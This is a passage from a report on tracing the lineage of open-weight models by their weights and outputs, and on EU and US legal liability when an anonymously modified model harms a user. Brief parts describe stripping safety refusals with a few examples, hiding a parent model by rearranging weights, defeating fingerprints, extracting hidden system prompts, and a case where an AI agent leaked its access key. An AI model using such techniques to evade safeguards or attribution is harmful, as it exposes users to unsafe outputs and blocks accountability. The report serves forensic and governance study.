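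When people declare a model's parent, they usually name the right one, judging by one small check. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared the weights of models on Hugging Face with those of their declared parents and found that 2 of 101 labels didn't fit. A few other models were related to the listed parent but closer to another model. For example, one listed Qwen3-1.7B-Base as its parent, but its weights almost exactly matched Qwen3-1.7B, a later version that Alibaba had trained further. The two names differ by one word, so this may be an honest mistake. Ritch expects a larger search to find more mismatches.

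### How quickly use restrictions disappear

Some developers attach conditions to an open-weight model, such as a ban on using it for surveillance or writing malware. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined how long these conditions stay visible as people modify a model and others modify the result. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and found about a million links between a model and one derived directly from it. The linked models included 1,916 originals with use restrictions and 133,812 models descended from them within ten steps.

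The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. After h steps it was roughly

share = (1/2)^(h/1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's abilities automatically, but the restriction stays visible only if the uploader states it again. Merging adds a small further loss. When a merge combined restricted and unrestricted parents, the new model had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions.

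Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants that anyone could audit, meaning that the public records of the model and its ancestors were enough to work out its terms. This share was 38% after one step, rose above 50% at times between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. The temporary rise may have occurred because people prefer to build on well-documented models. The two measures can differ a lot for the same model. If somebody fine-tunes a restricted model and releases it under a clear permissive licence, the restriction is no longer visible, but an auditor may still be able to work out what happened.

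They call the step at which no more than 20% of models are auditable the "governance horizon". It comes at step seven, or at step one if the cutoff is 40%. Some models are well past either point. YamshadowExperiment28-7B, the merged model whose ancestry Hu and colleagues traced, had 14 merges in its longest branch.

The real losses may be greater than these figures. Xu and colleagues had to build the family trees from declared parents, descriptions and file names, so the trees leave out models whose parents couldn't be identified from these sources. Their program for recognising restrictions found 91% of those in a set of 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model.

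For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at the Python registry PyPI, where packages list the other packages they need in a form that software can read. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence with strict conditions on reuse, and scored the licences of the packages that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. By contrast, the formula for models gives 7% after five steps.

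This suggests that openness alone doesn't make restrictions disappear. However, the two studies measured different things, and the GPL is an old, well-known licence with explicit rules about passing it on. Part of the difference may therefore come from the licences rather than from how the registries record dependencies.

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that Hugging Face could adopt for models with no clear licence. Under two of them, such a model inherits its ancestors' terms. One uses the strictest terms and the other applies only if the ancestors' terms agree, but these two rules gave almost the same results. The third rule requires every model to have declared terms, and the site assigns restrictive ones if there is nothing to inherit. The table shows the average step at which no more than 20% of models would be auditable.

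| Share of unclear models that the rule reaches | Take over the strictest terms | Require a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance does little until the rule reaches almost every model, because in many families no model has stated terms to inherit. A mandatory declaration helps sooner because it also covers these families. But it fills the gaps by assumption, so a model whose maker never wanted a restriction would get one by default, and the record would be complete but wrong. The results at 75% also varied widely, from 8 steps to more than 30 for the mandatory declaration, depending on which models the rule happened to reach.

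### Finding a parent from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights can reveal a parent model that nobody declared. The tool described in *modelDNA*, which two independent developers released in July 2026, downloads only part of the file. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes.

The tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table of weights. The positions of the blocks depend only on the table's size and its place in the model, so the tool samples two models with the same structure at the same positions. It then calculates the cosine of the two samples, which is 1 if one list of numbers is a multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

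The tool also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, some small sets of scaling factors, and a mathematical summary of each table that doesn't change if someone reorders the rows. It stores samples from 37 base models for comparison. These include OpenLLaMA, which has the same structure as Meta's Llama but different weights because its developers trained it independently. Such pairs show how similar two models can be without copying.

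A formula turns the measurements into a probability that the models are related. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or more and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 "suggestive, not conclusive". If it can't make one of the measurements, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing data isn't counted as evidence of copying. It can also return no verdict. The developers chose these cautious rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

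The test covered 15 models whose parents could be confirmed from the documents of the organisations involved. For the 13 scored models, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

The developers kept the other two models separate because they expected the tool to fail on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers had built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool found no match for it. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool can't unpack. The tool ranked the true parent first but gave no verdict.

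Fifteen models is a very small sample for a site with millions. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. Even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁷) when one model is compared with all 37 base models, again assuming independence.

When a model is heavily compressed, to 4 bits, the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning. The tool can still find the parent, but it can't detect whether somebody also altered the model. This would matter to a company that downloads a compressed file and wants to know whether someone has removed its refusals.

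### Recovering a merge recipe

The earlier toy example merged models A (11, 10, 10) and B (10, 12, 10), which share the base (10, 10, 10). The result was (10.6, 10.8, 10). Someone who has all four models can work out how much of each parent went into the merge.

Subtracting the base from the merged model leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting it from the parents leaves (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. If a and b are the parents' shares, then

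a × (1, 0, 0) + b × (0, 2, 0) = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The first position gives a = 0.6. The second gives 2b = 0.8, so b = 0.4.

Subtracting the base is important because the parents' full weights are so similar that small errors in the data can produce completely different shares. In this example, the full weights of A and B have a cosine of 0.993, and for real parents it is typically above 0.99. The changes from the base are much easier to tell apart, with a cosine of 0 in the example.

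With real models the equation never holds exactly, so *modelDNA* looks for the shares that come closest to satisfying it across about 500,000 sampled weights. The method worked well on merges whose authors had published their recipes. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B's author had used different shares in different layers, and the tool recovered that pattern too.

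The tool nevertheless labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous". It labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The threshold is that high because adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25% by chance. For Monarch-7B the figure was 21.9%, partly because its author merged the parents with DARE, which randomly discards many of the changes.

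The investigator also has to know which parent models to test. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned version of Monarch-7B, and the tool correctly gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. When the candidates included only older ancestors, one of them got a share of 0.44, which could be mistaken for a proportion used to make the model. The same problem arises if the parent has been deleted and nobody has kept a copy.

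### Which of two models came first?

A cosine is the same whichever model comes first in the calculation, so it can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. The direction matters if someone finds a flaw such as a backdoor in one of them, because only the child can inherit it from the other. *modelDNA* mostly avoids the problem by comparing models with well-known base models, which it assumes came first.

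Ritch's method, Spanner, can compare models of different sizes and models that split text into tokens differently, but it also doesn't show which of two models was derived from the other. It measures a distance that runs from 0 for identical models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Comparing every pair among 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each would cost about $30 and take 17 hours, not counting the downloads. At that price, a hosting site could routinely check declared parent models.

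*Witness Overlap* uses a third model from the same family to identify which of two models is the parent. Suppose an investigator has the base, model A and model B from the toy merge, but doesn't know whether the base or A came first. From the base, the step to A is (1, 0, 0) and the step to B is (0, 2, 0). These are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From A, the step to the base is (−1, 0, 0) and the step to B is (−1, 2, 0). Both steps undo A's change, so their cosine is higher, at about 0.45. The method picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent, so here it correctly picks the base.

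The method depends on separate fine-tuning runs changing a model in mostly unrelated directions, which they usually do. On 176 language models from 16 families, it identified the direction of descent correctly 95.3% of the time. It is less reliable if two descendants have changed in similar ways, or if the child changed much less than the third model did.

These methods don't work on a model available only through an online service, because outsiders can't see its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the training texts, and models later derived from it inherit some of that increase.

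Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths to get model M, then fine-tunes M on translation to get model T. T is better than M only at translation but better than the base at both tasks, so M is the more likely parent. M is also worse than T at translation, which shows that T isn't the parent of M.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 family trees they had made, most with seven models, where a random guess would find the right parent 17% of the time. Their main method was right 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with only similar ones. A simpler version scored 84% and 50%, respectively. Both versions excluded merges, and the investigators knew which tasks the models had been learning and had every model in the family. A company checking a contractor's work might meet these conditions, but someone with an unexplained file from a forum probably wouldn't.

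| Method | What the investigator needs | Does it show direction? | Result in its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *modelDNA* | Samples of the weights, and known base models | No, it assumes the base came first | Right parent for 13 of 13 models |
| Spanner | Full weights of both models | No | Detected 82 of 83 parent–child pairs |
| *Witness Overlap* | Full weights of both models and of a third from the same family | Yes | 95.3% of directions right |
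| Fine-tuning path inference | Probabilities for chosen texts, the original model and a list of training tasks | Yes | 74% of parents right with the training examples, 56% without |

The tests used different models and asked different questions, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released an open-weight model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

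*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on a comparison of how widely the weights vary in each layer. The comparison covered four kinds of weight matrix, giving each model four curves from its first layer to its last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

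Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said Huawei had not made Pangu by further training another company's model. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's code. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, and the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. But the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, so the notice doesn't show where the weights came from. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists another allegation, from a former employee, that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

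The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested HonestAGI's measure on other models. They compared pairs of models trained independently by different developers with pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as two Qwen models. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially, even around a cutoff of 0.92. Chen, Shang and Liu rescaled the scores, so this cutoff may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's 0.927.

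The measure does give high scores to models that share a base, so the result was a good reason to investigate further. It didn't prove that Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, and it was even weaker evidence of what individual employees knew. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct. They also presented the case as evidence that their fingerprint survives training on trillions of tokens, which assumes the accusation is true.

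The accusers were hard to identify. The paper lists six names, with a group e-mail address and no employer or university. Zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Both models were public, so others could in principle repeat the calculation, but *modelDNA* notes that no neutral party was able to do so at the time. It was also unclear who could have answered for the damage to Huawei's engineers if the accusation was wrong.

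Other people have since built HonestAGI's measure into their own tools. *modelDNA* uses it as one of four kinds of evidence, alongside comparisons with unrelated models that make a score like 0.927 easier to interpret. Spanner, which can compare models with different structures, could provide a more independent check of the original accusation.

### Reflection-70B and its online service

Matt Shumer announced Reflection-70B on 5 September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. The downloadable weights didn't bear out the claims about them. There was also an online service, and *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) reproduces a post from 8 September in which a user called Joseph alleged that the service was really Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with an added prompt. Joseph also alleged that the operators were filtering the word "claude"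 out of its answers.

Comparing the downloadable weights couldn't settle this allegation, because the operator of a service can connect it to any model. People could only study the service's answers, and the operator could change the model at any time, so anyone who tested the service in those first days couldn't be sure which model they had tested. A trustworthy record would have had to cover the service as well as the weights.

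### How to hide a parent

A person can change a model's weights without changing its answers. Suppose one simple model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 6, while another multiplies it by 3 and then by 4. Both multiply the input by 12, but they have no weights in common. Large models allow many changes of this kind, such as reordering the units within a layer.

This defeats a direct comparison of the weights, but some other measurements still work. In Ritch's tests, changes that preserved a model's behaviour never moved it by more than 0.000005 on Spanner's scale. *modelDNA* treats a mismatch between its measurements as suspicious in itself, since a model that looks different in a direct comparison but similar in the more robust one may have had its weights rearranged.

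These methods may not work against a determined opponent. Ritch didn't test Spanner against anyone trying to fool it, and *Witness Overlap* doesn't test deliberate tampering either. *modelDNA* cites work by Nasery and colleagues, who defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. But hiding a parent model takes effort, and many people who don't name the parent are probably just in a hurry, so weight comparisons should work well on their models.

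Further training can also unintentionally hide a model's parent. In Ritch's data, nine models that developers had trained much further on general text had a median distance of 1.44 from their parents, compared with 1.57 for unrelated models. Some of the nine were almost impossible to distinguish from unrelated models.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up some of the teacher's abilities without copying any of its weights, so comparing weights doesn't reveal the connection. Ritch measured four student-teacher pairs and got a median distance of 1.57, the same as for unrelated models.

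Comparing the models' answers can also be misleading, though it seems more promising. *TokenPrint* (2026) sampled the first token of DeepSeek-V3's answers to a set of test prompts and measured how often other models' most likely first token was the same. Four models that had learned from DeepSeek's outputs agreed with it 77% to 85% of the time. Two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed 86% of the time and a model called InternLM 85%, so anyone who assumed the closest match was distilled from DeepSeek would have wrongly picked a Qwen3 model.

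A comparison with the student's own base model can be more informative. One of the four was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that agreed with DeepSeek-V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama-3.1-8B itself. The increase suggests that the student moved towards DeepSeek, but an investigator can only measure it if they already know the base model. Similar training data could also cause an increase, which illustrates Finlayson's general point that similarity between models does not establish provenance.

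A developer can prepare for this by watermarking a model's outputs with a faint statistical pattern. Finlayson cites research by Sander and colleagues showing that the pattern can carry over to models trained on those outputs. But the developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the outputs, so it can't help with models that people have already distilled.

### Dating prompts and recipes

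A prompt normally leaves no trace in a model's weights. People can reword it, and two people can easily think of the same short instruction. The best evidence of origin is usually a dated copy. It shows that the idea was public by that date, but not that the person who posted it thought of it first or that later users had read the post. For example, kaiokendev and researchers at Meta published the same way of extending a context window at about the same time, and the dates can't show whether either had heard of the other's work.

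Some dates are also easy to change. A person can set the date on their own files, and the software that keeps a project's version history normally takes dates from the contributor's computer. A copy in an independent archive is better evidence and survives if the author deletes the original. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub but remained available on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. But an archive has only the pages it saved in time, and a conversation in a private chat group may leave no public record.

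Finlayson warns developers of online services not to rely on their prompts staying secret. Researchers have got models to repeat their hidden instructions, and have trained other models to reconstruct them from outputs. An investigator could compare the recovered text with published prompts. A close match would be good evidence that the operator had used the published wording, but not that the person who published it was its original author.

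A training recipe affects the weights, but it is hard to work out the recipe from them. Finlayson calls this an open question. One idea is to look for signs of Muon, a method of adjusting weights during training that might leave a recognisable pattern. As of April 2026, nobody had researched whether this works. If it did, it would show that a developer had used Muon, but dates and archives would still be needed to establish whose recipe they had followed.

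### From a parent model to a person

Suppose an investigator shows that a harmful file was derived from a Mistral model. Anyone who downloaded that model could have made the harmful change, and the weights don't contain the name of whoever did.

If the nearest match is a hobbyist's upload rather than a company's model, the search gets closer to a person, because the investigator has an account name and a date. But the account's owner may only have repackaged the file, and the person who made the harmful change may have downloaded it from there and never published anything else.

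Connecting an account to a person takes other evidence, such as login records, payment details or a mistake by that person. Even a mistake may not be enough. In the JFrog case, the AI agent leaked its own access key, but JFrog still couldn't name the person directing it.

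## Who is legally liable when the author cannot be found?

A hypothetical case shows how the law treats a chain of people when some of them can be traced only to an account name.

A company releases an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A Hugging Face user called nightjar7 merges two fine-tuned versions of it. Somebody had removed the safeguards from one of them, but nightjar7's page doesn't mention this. Another account, packrat, uploads a 4-bit copy of the merged model. Nobody knows who is behind either account. In January 2027 a German firm builds that copy into a paid app that answers questions about cleaning and repairs. Marta, a customer, asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the app tells her to mix two products that together give off a poisonous gas. She spends a week in hospital and loses a month's income.

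### When does a modifier become a provider?

The EU's AI Act has rules for people who modify models, but it wouldn't get Marta any money. It requires companies to document and in some cases test their AI, and regulators can fine those that don't. The Act matters to her mainly because anyone required to keep records may have evidence she could use.

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, but doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's main indicator of such a difference is that the modification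 used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The original model in Marta's case took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the line is at 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 24,000 times too little. To reach the line, someone would have to train the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

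Merging takes far less computation. A weighted average needs two multiplications and an addition per weight, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for the whole model. Even if the Commission also counted the fine-tuning of both parent models, at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each, nightjar7's total would be less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

The Commission sets a different threshold for modifiers who can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. Missing records can therefore make the test stricter, since this threshold is 30 times lower than the normal one for Marta's model. Nightjar7 would still be about 400 times below it.

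### What the compute test misses

Few hobbyist modifications use anywhere near a third of the compute used to train the original model. Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to undo most of one model's refusals. Compressing a model usually involves no training, and adding a prompt, scaffold or skill doesn't change the weights.

The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the compute test at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". A high threshold is sensible in that compute is fairly easy to estimate and most people who fine-tune a model couldn't cope with the paperwork of a large developer. But compute is a poor measure of danger when the change removes something from the model.

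The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a modification below it as significant because of its effect on systemic risk. Even then, the Act would probably not apply to someone like nightjar7, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That can include giving a model away, but a hobbyist's upload is unlikely to qualify.

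Responsibility for changes below the threshold is also unclear. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that it seems to stay with the original provider, even if that provider had nothing to do with the change. Modifiers have no duty to tell the provider about their changes. Orrick suggests that providers require reports and audits by contract, which could work with a business customer but not with someone who downloads a model under an invented name. Tighter licence terms could also lose the provider the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Orrick adds that the guidelines don't settle whether one modifier's successive changes count together. If several people modify a model in turn, there may be nobody who could add up the changes.

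The German firm is easier to classify. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of an AI system but not of the model. Its duties depend on what the system is for. The strictest rules, for high-risk uses such as recruitment, start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An app about cleaning probably isn't one of those uses.

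The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office's newer list of answers on modified models links obligations to the level of modification and to who has operational control over the resulting system.

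### Why the firm would probably have to pay

Marta's best route to compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May 2026). The old rules still apply to earlier products.

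The firm is the app's manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The model is a component, and a manufacturer is liable for defects in the components it builds in. The European Parliament and Council describe a nearly identical case in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. If a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product, an injured person can hold the manufacturer liable but not the software's author.

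Marta has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and they are entitled to expect that a cleaning app won't expose them to harmful gas. She can ask the court to make the firm disclose relevant evidence. The firm has no records from nightjar7 to disclose, but her claim can still succeed. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the firm has to prove otherwise. She doesn't have to identify which parent model caused the defect.

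The firm can't reduce its liability to Marta by blaming nightjar7, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't change what a manufacturer owes. The firm can't exclude that liability in its terms of use either, and a notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't make an unsafe app safe.

A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would fail here because a few test questions about cleaning products would have revealed the problem. In countries that allow it, it might succeed if the model contained a backdoor that no known test could detect. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Germany's draft law kept the defence and Finland's left it out.

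The directive covers only some kinds of loss. Marta can claim for her injury and the income she lost because of it, and she could also claim if the app had destroyed her private files. She couldn't claim if bad advice had merely led her to overpay a plumber. Similarly, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Companies can't claim under the directive, so a small business that relied on the app would need another legal basis.

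### Is bad advice a defective product?

The firm might object that it only gave Marta information, and under the directive information isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than the correct two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

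That decision applied the old directive to a newspaper, which only prints what somebody has written. Marta's app produced its answer by running software, which the new directive treats as a product that can cause damage when it runs. A court would therefore probably find the app defective, but no court has applied the new rules yet. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

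The exclusion of information matters more to people who publish techniques. A post that explains how to merge models is information, and the European Parliament and Council also exclude "the mere source code of software". Someone who writes a prompt or a training recipe is therefore not its manufacturer. Weights are harder to classify because they are data, like the contents of a music file, but also largely determine what a program does. However they are classified, they become part of a firm's product once the firm builds them into an app.

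### Can a modifier be a manufacturer?

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules provide no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

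This test has no compute threshold, and the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A change that uses little compute could therefore make someone a manufacturer under the directive without making them a provider under the Act.

Nightjar7's merge meets the second condition because it increased the risk. Whether it meets the first is less certain, because the original developer may have written in its risk assessment that people would remove the safeguards, in which case nightjar7's change was arguably foreseen. The wording allows the developer's foresight to protect the modifier, though that would be an odd result. Packrat's compression probably isn't substantial, since Kurt's tests showed that a good 4-bit copy performs almost as well as the original.

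A modifier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. The maker of an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, might be able to prove this. It would be much harder for nightjar7 to do so, because averaging blends the parent models' weights throughout the model.

None of this is likely to matter for nightjar7, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository isn't in itself a commercial activity. Many merged models have no licence, so they may not legally be open-source software. But a hobbyist who doesn't supply a model commercially has a separate defence, because they haven't placed it on the market.

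Nightjar7 would lose this protection by charging for the model or, in most cases, by requiring users' personal data in return. A modification that a company commissions, as Venice.ai did with its version of Dolphin, is also harder to call non-commercial. Januschewsky (2026) thinks in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website would probably not qualify for the exclusion. By the same reasoning, a company that gives away an open-weight model to promote its paid services may be acting commercially.

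### Could Marta sue the original developer?

The company that trained the original model is easy to find and may have far more money than the German firm. If it released the model commercially, the open-source exclusion doesn't apply. Its obvious defence is that its own model would have refused to give dangerous advice, so the defect appeared later.

However, a manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control. Modifications by others count as within its control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" them. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer consented to nightjar7's merge and is liable for the result.

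The developer can partly rely on the recitals, in which the European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A licence goes further because it grants permission, but permitting anyone to make any change is very different from approving a particular one. The text doesn't rule out the literal reading, but courts will probably reject it because it would make the developer liable for changes it had never heard of and give companies a strong reason to stop releasing open-weight models.

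### If nobody can find the seller

If the app came from a firm outside the EU that has since vanished, Marta can claim against the company that imported it into the EU or the firm's authorised representative there. If neither exists, she can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. That last option was designed for parcels and is little use for a download.

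If Marta can't identify any of these in the EU, she can turn to a distributor, such as an online shop that resells the app. She asks the shop to name either a liable company in the EU or the distributor that supplied it with the app. If the shop doesn't do so within one month, it becomes liable itself. This gives shops a reason to find out who their suppliers are before anything goes wrong. The directive doesn't specify whether an account name is enough, but accepting one would make little sense, since the rule is meant to give Marta someone to sue.

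The one-month rule also covers some online platforms where consumers buy from traders. A platform is liable only if it gave an average consumer the impression that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. An app shop that clearly names each seller may avoid liability. Hugging Face is even less likely to be liable in Marta's case, because nightjar7 wasn't a trader and Marta bought nothing there. Its duties to remove harmful files come from other laws.

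If all these people and companies are missing or bankrupt, EU countries may compensate victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

Marta would at least have time to search. She has three years to start proceedings, and that period begins only once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of someone liable, so a defendant can't use it up by hiding. She must also generally start within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear.

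### What happens to the firm's loss?

After paying Marta, the German firm can try to recover money from others who are liable under the directive. Nightjar7 and packrat aren't liable under it if they acted non-commercially, but both could still be liable for carelessness under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The firm would have to find them and prove they were at fault, and even then they might not be able to pay. In practice, the firm would probably bear the loss or pass it to an insurer.

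The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Making fault easier to prove would help in a claim against a known modifier, but it wouldn't identify nightjar7.

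### It depends on the country

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. As of August 2026, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

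Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October, Januschewsky reports, so Marta can rely on it. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If Marta lived in Austria and parliament missed the deadline, she generally couldn't sue another private party directly under the directive, but a court would have to interpret the old law as closely to the directive as possible. If that didn't help, she might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for acting too late.

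National differences could also affect distributors. Freeman and colleagues describe a Danish draft that would make distributors liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. This would cover negligence by a business further up the supply chain, so a Danish shop might have to pay for a mistake by somebody it can't identify. The directive normally forbids stricter national rules, and Reed Smith expects this could become an issue in court.

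### The same case in the United States

Now suppose Marta and the firm are in California. The US has no general federal law on product liability, so her claim would depend mostly on state law, much of it made by judges.

A business that sells a defective product under its own name is usually liable even if it wasn't at fault and someone else made the product. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable. The company behind Marta's app would probably argue that the bad cleaning tip she complains about is an idea rather than a defect in the app.

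She could also claim negligence. For this she has to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the app has 20,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs $50,000. The expected loss is 20,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $100,000. If $2,000 worth of testing would prevent half of these injuries, it would save $50,000 on average, so it was careless to skip it.

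The formula is harder to apply to nightjar7, who couldn't know how many people would use the model or what for. But nightjar7 could have taken a useful precaution with almost no effort by adding a sentence to the model's page warning that one of its parent models had lost its safeguards.

Marta would argue that anyone who publishes a model on a site for developers can foresee that somebody will build a product with it. Nightjar7's lawyer would answer that the real cause was the firm's failure to test the model. Foreseeable carelessness by a second person doesn't usually excuse the first, but a court could also decide that nightjar7 owed no duty to strangers. Marta's claim would be stronger if nightjar7 had falsely described the model as safe.

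To identify an anonymous defendant in the US, Marta can sue "John Doe" and ask the court to order Hugging Face to hand over the account's records. Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim is serious. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court also required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous person, who could then object. The records may contain only a throwaway e-mail address.

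### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

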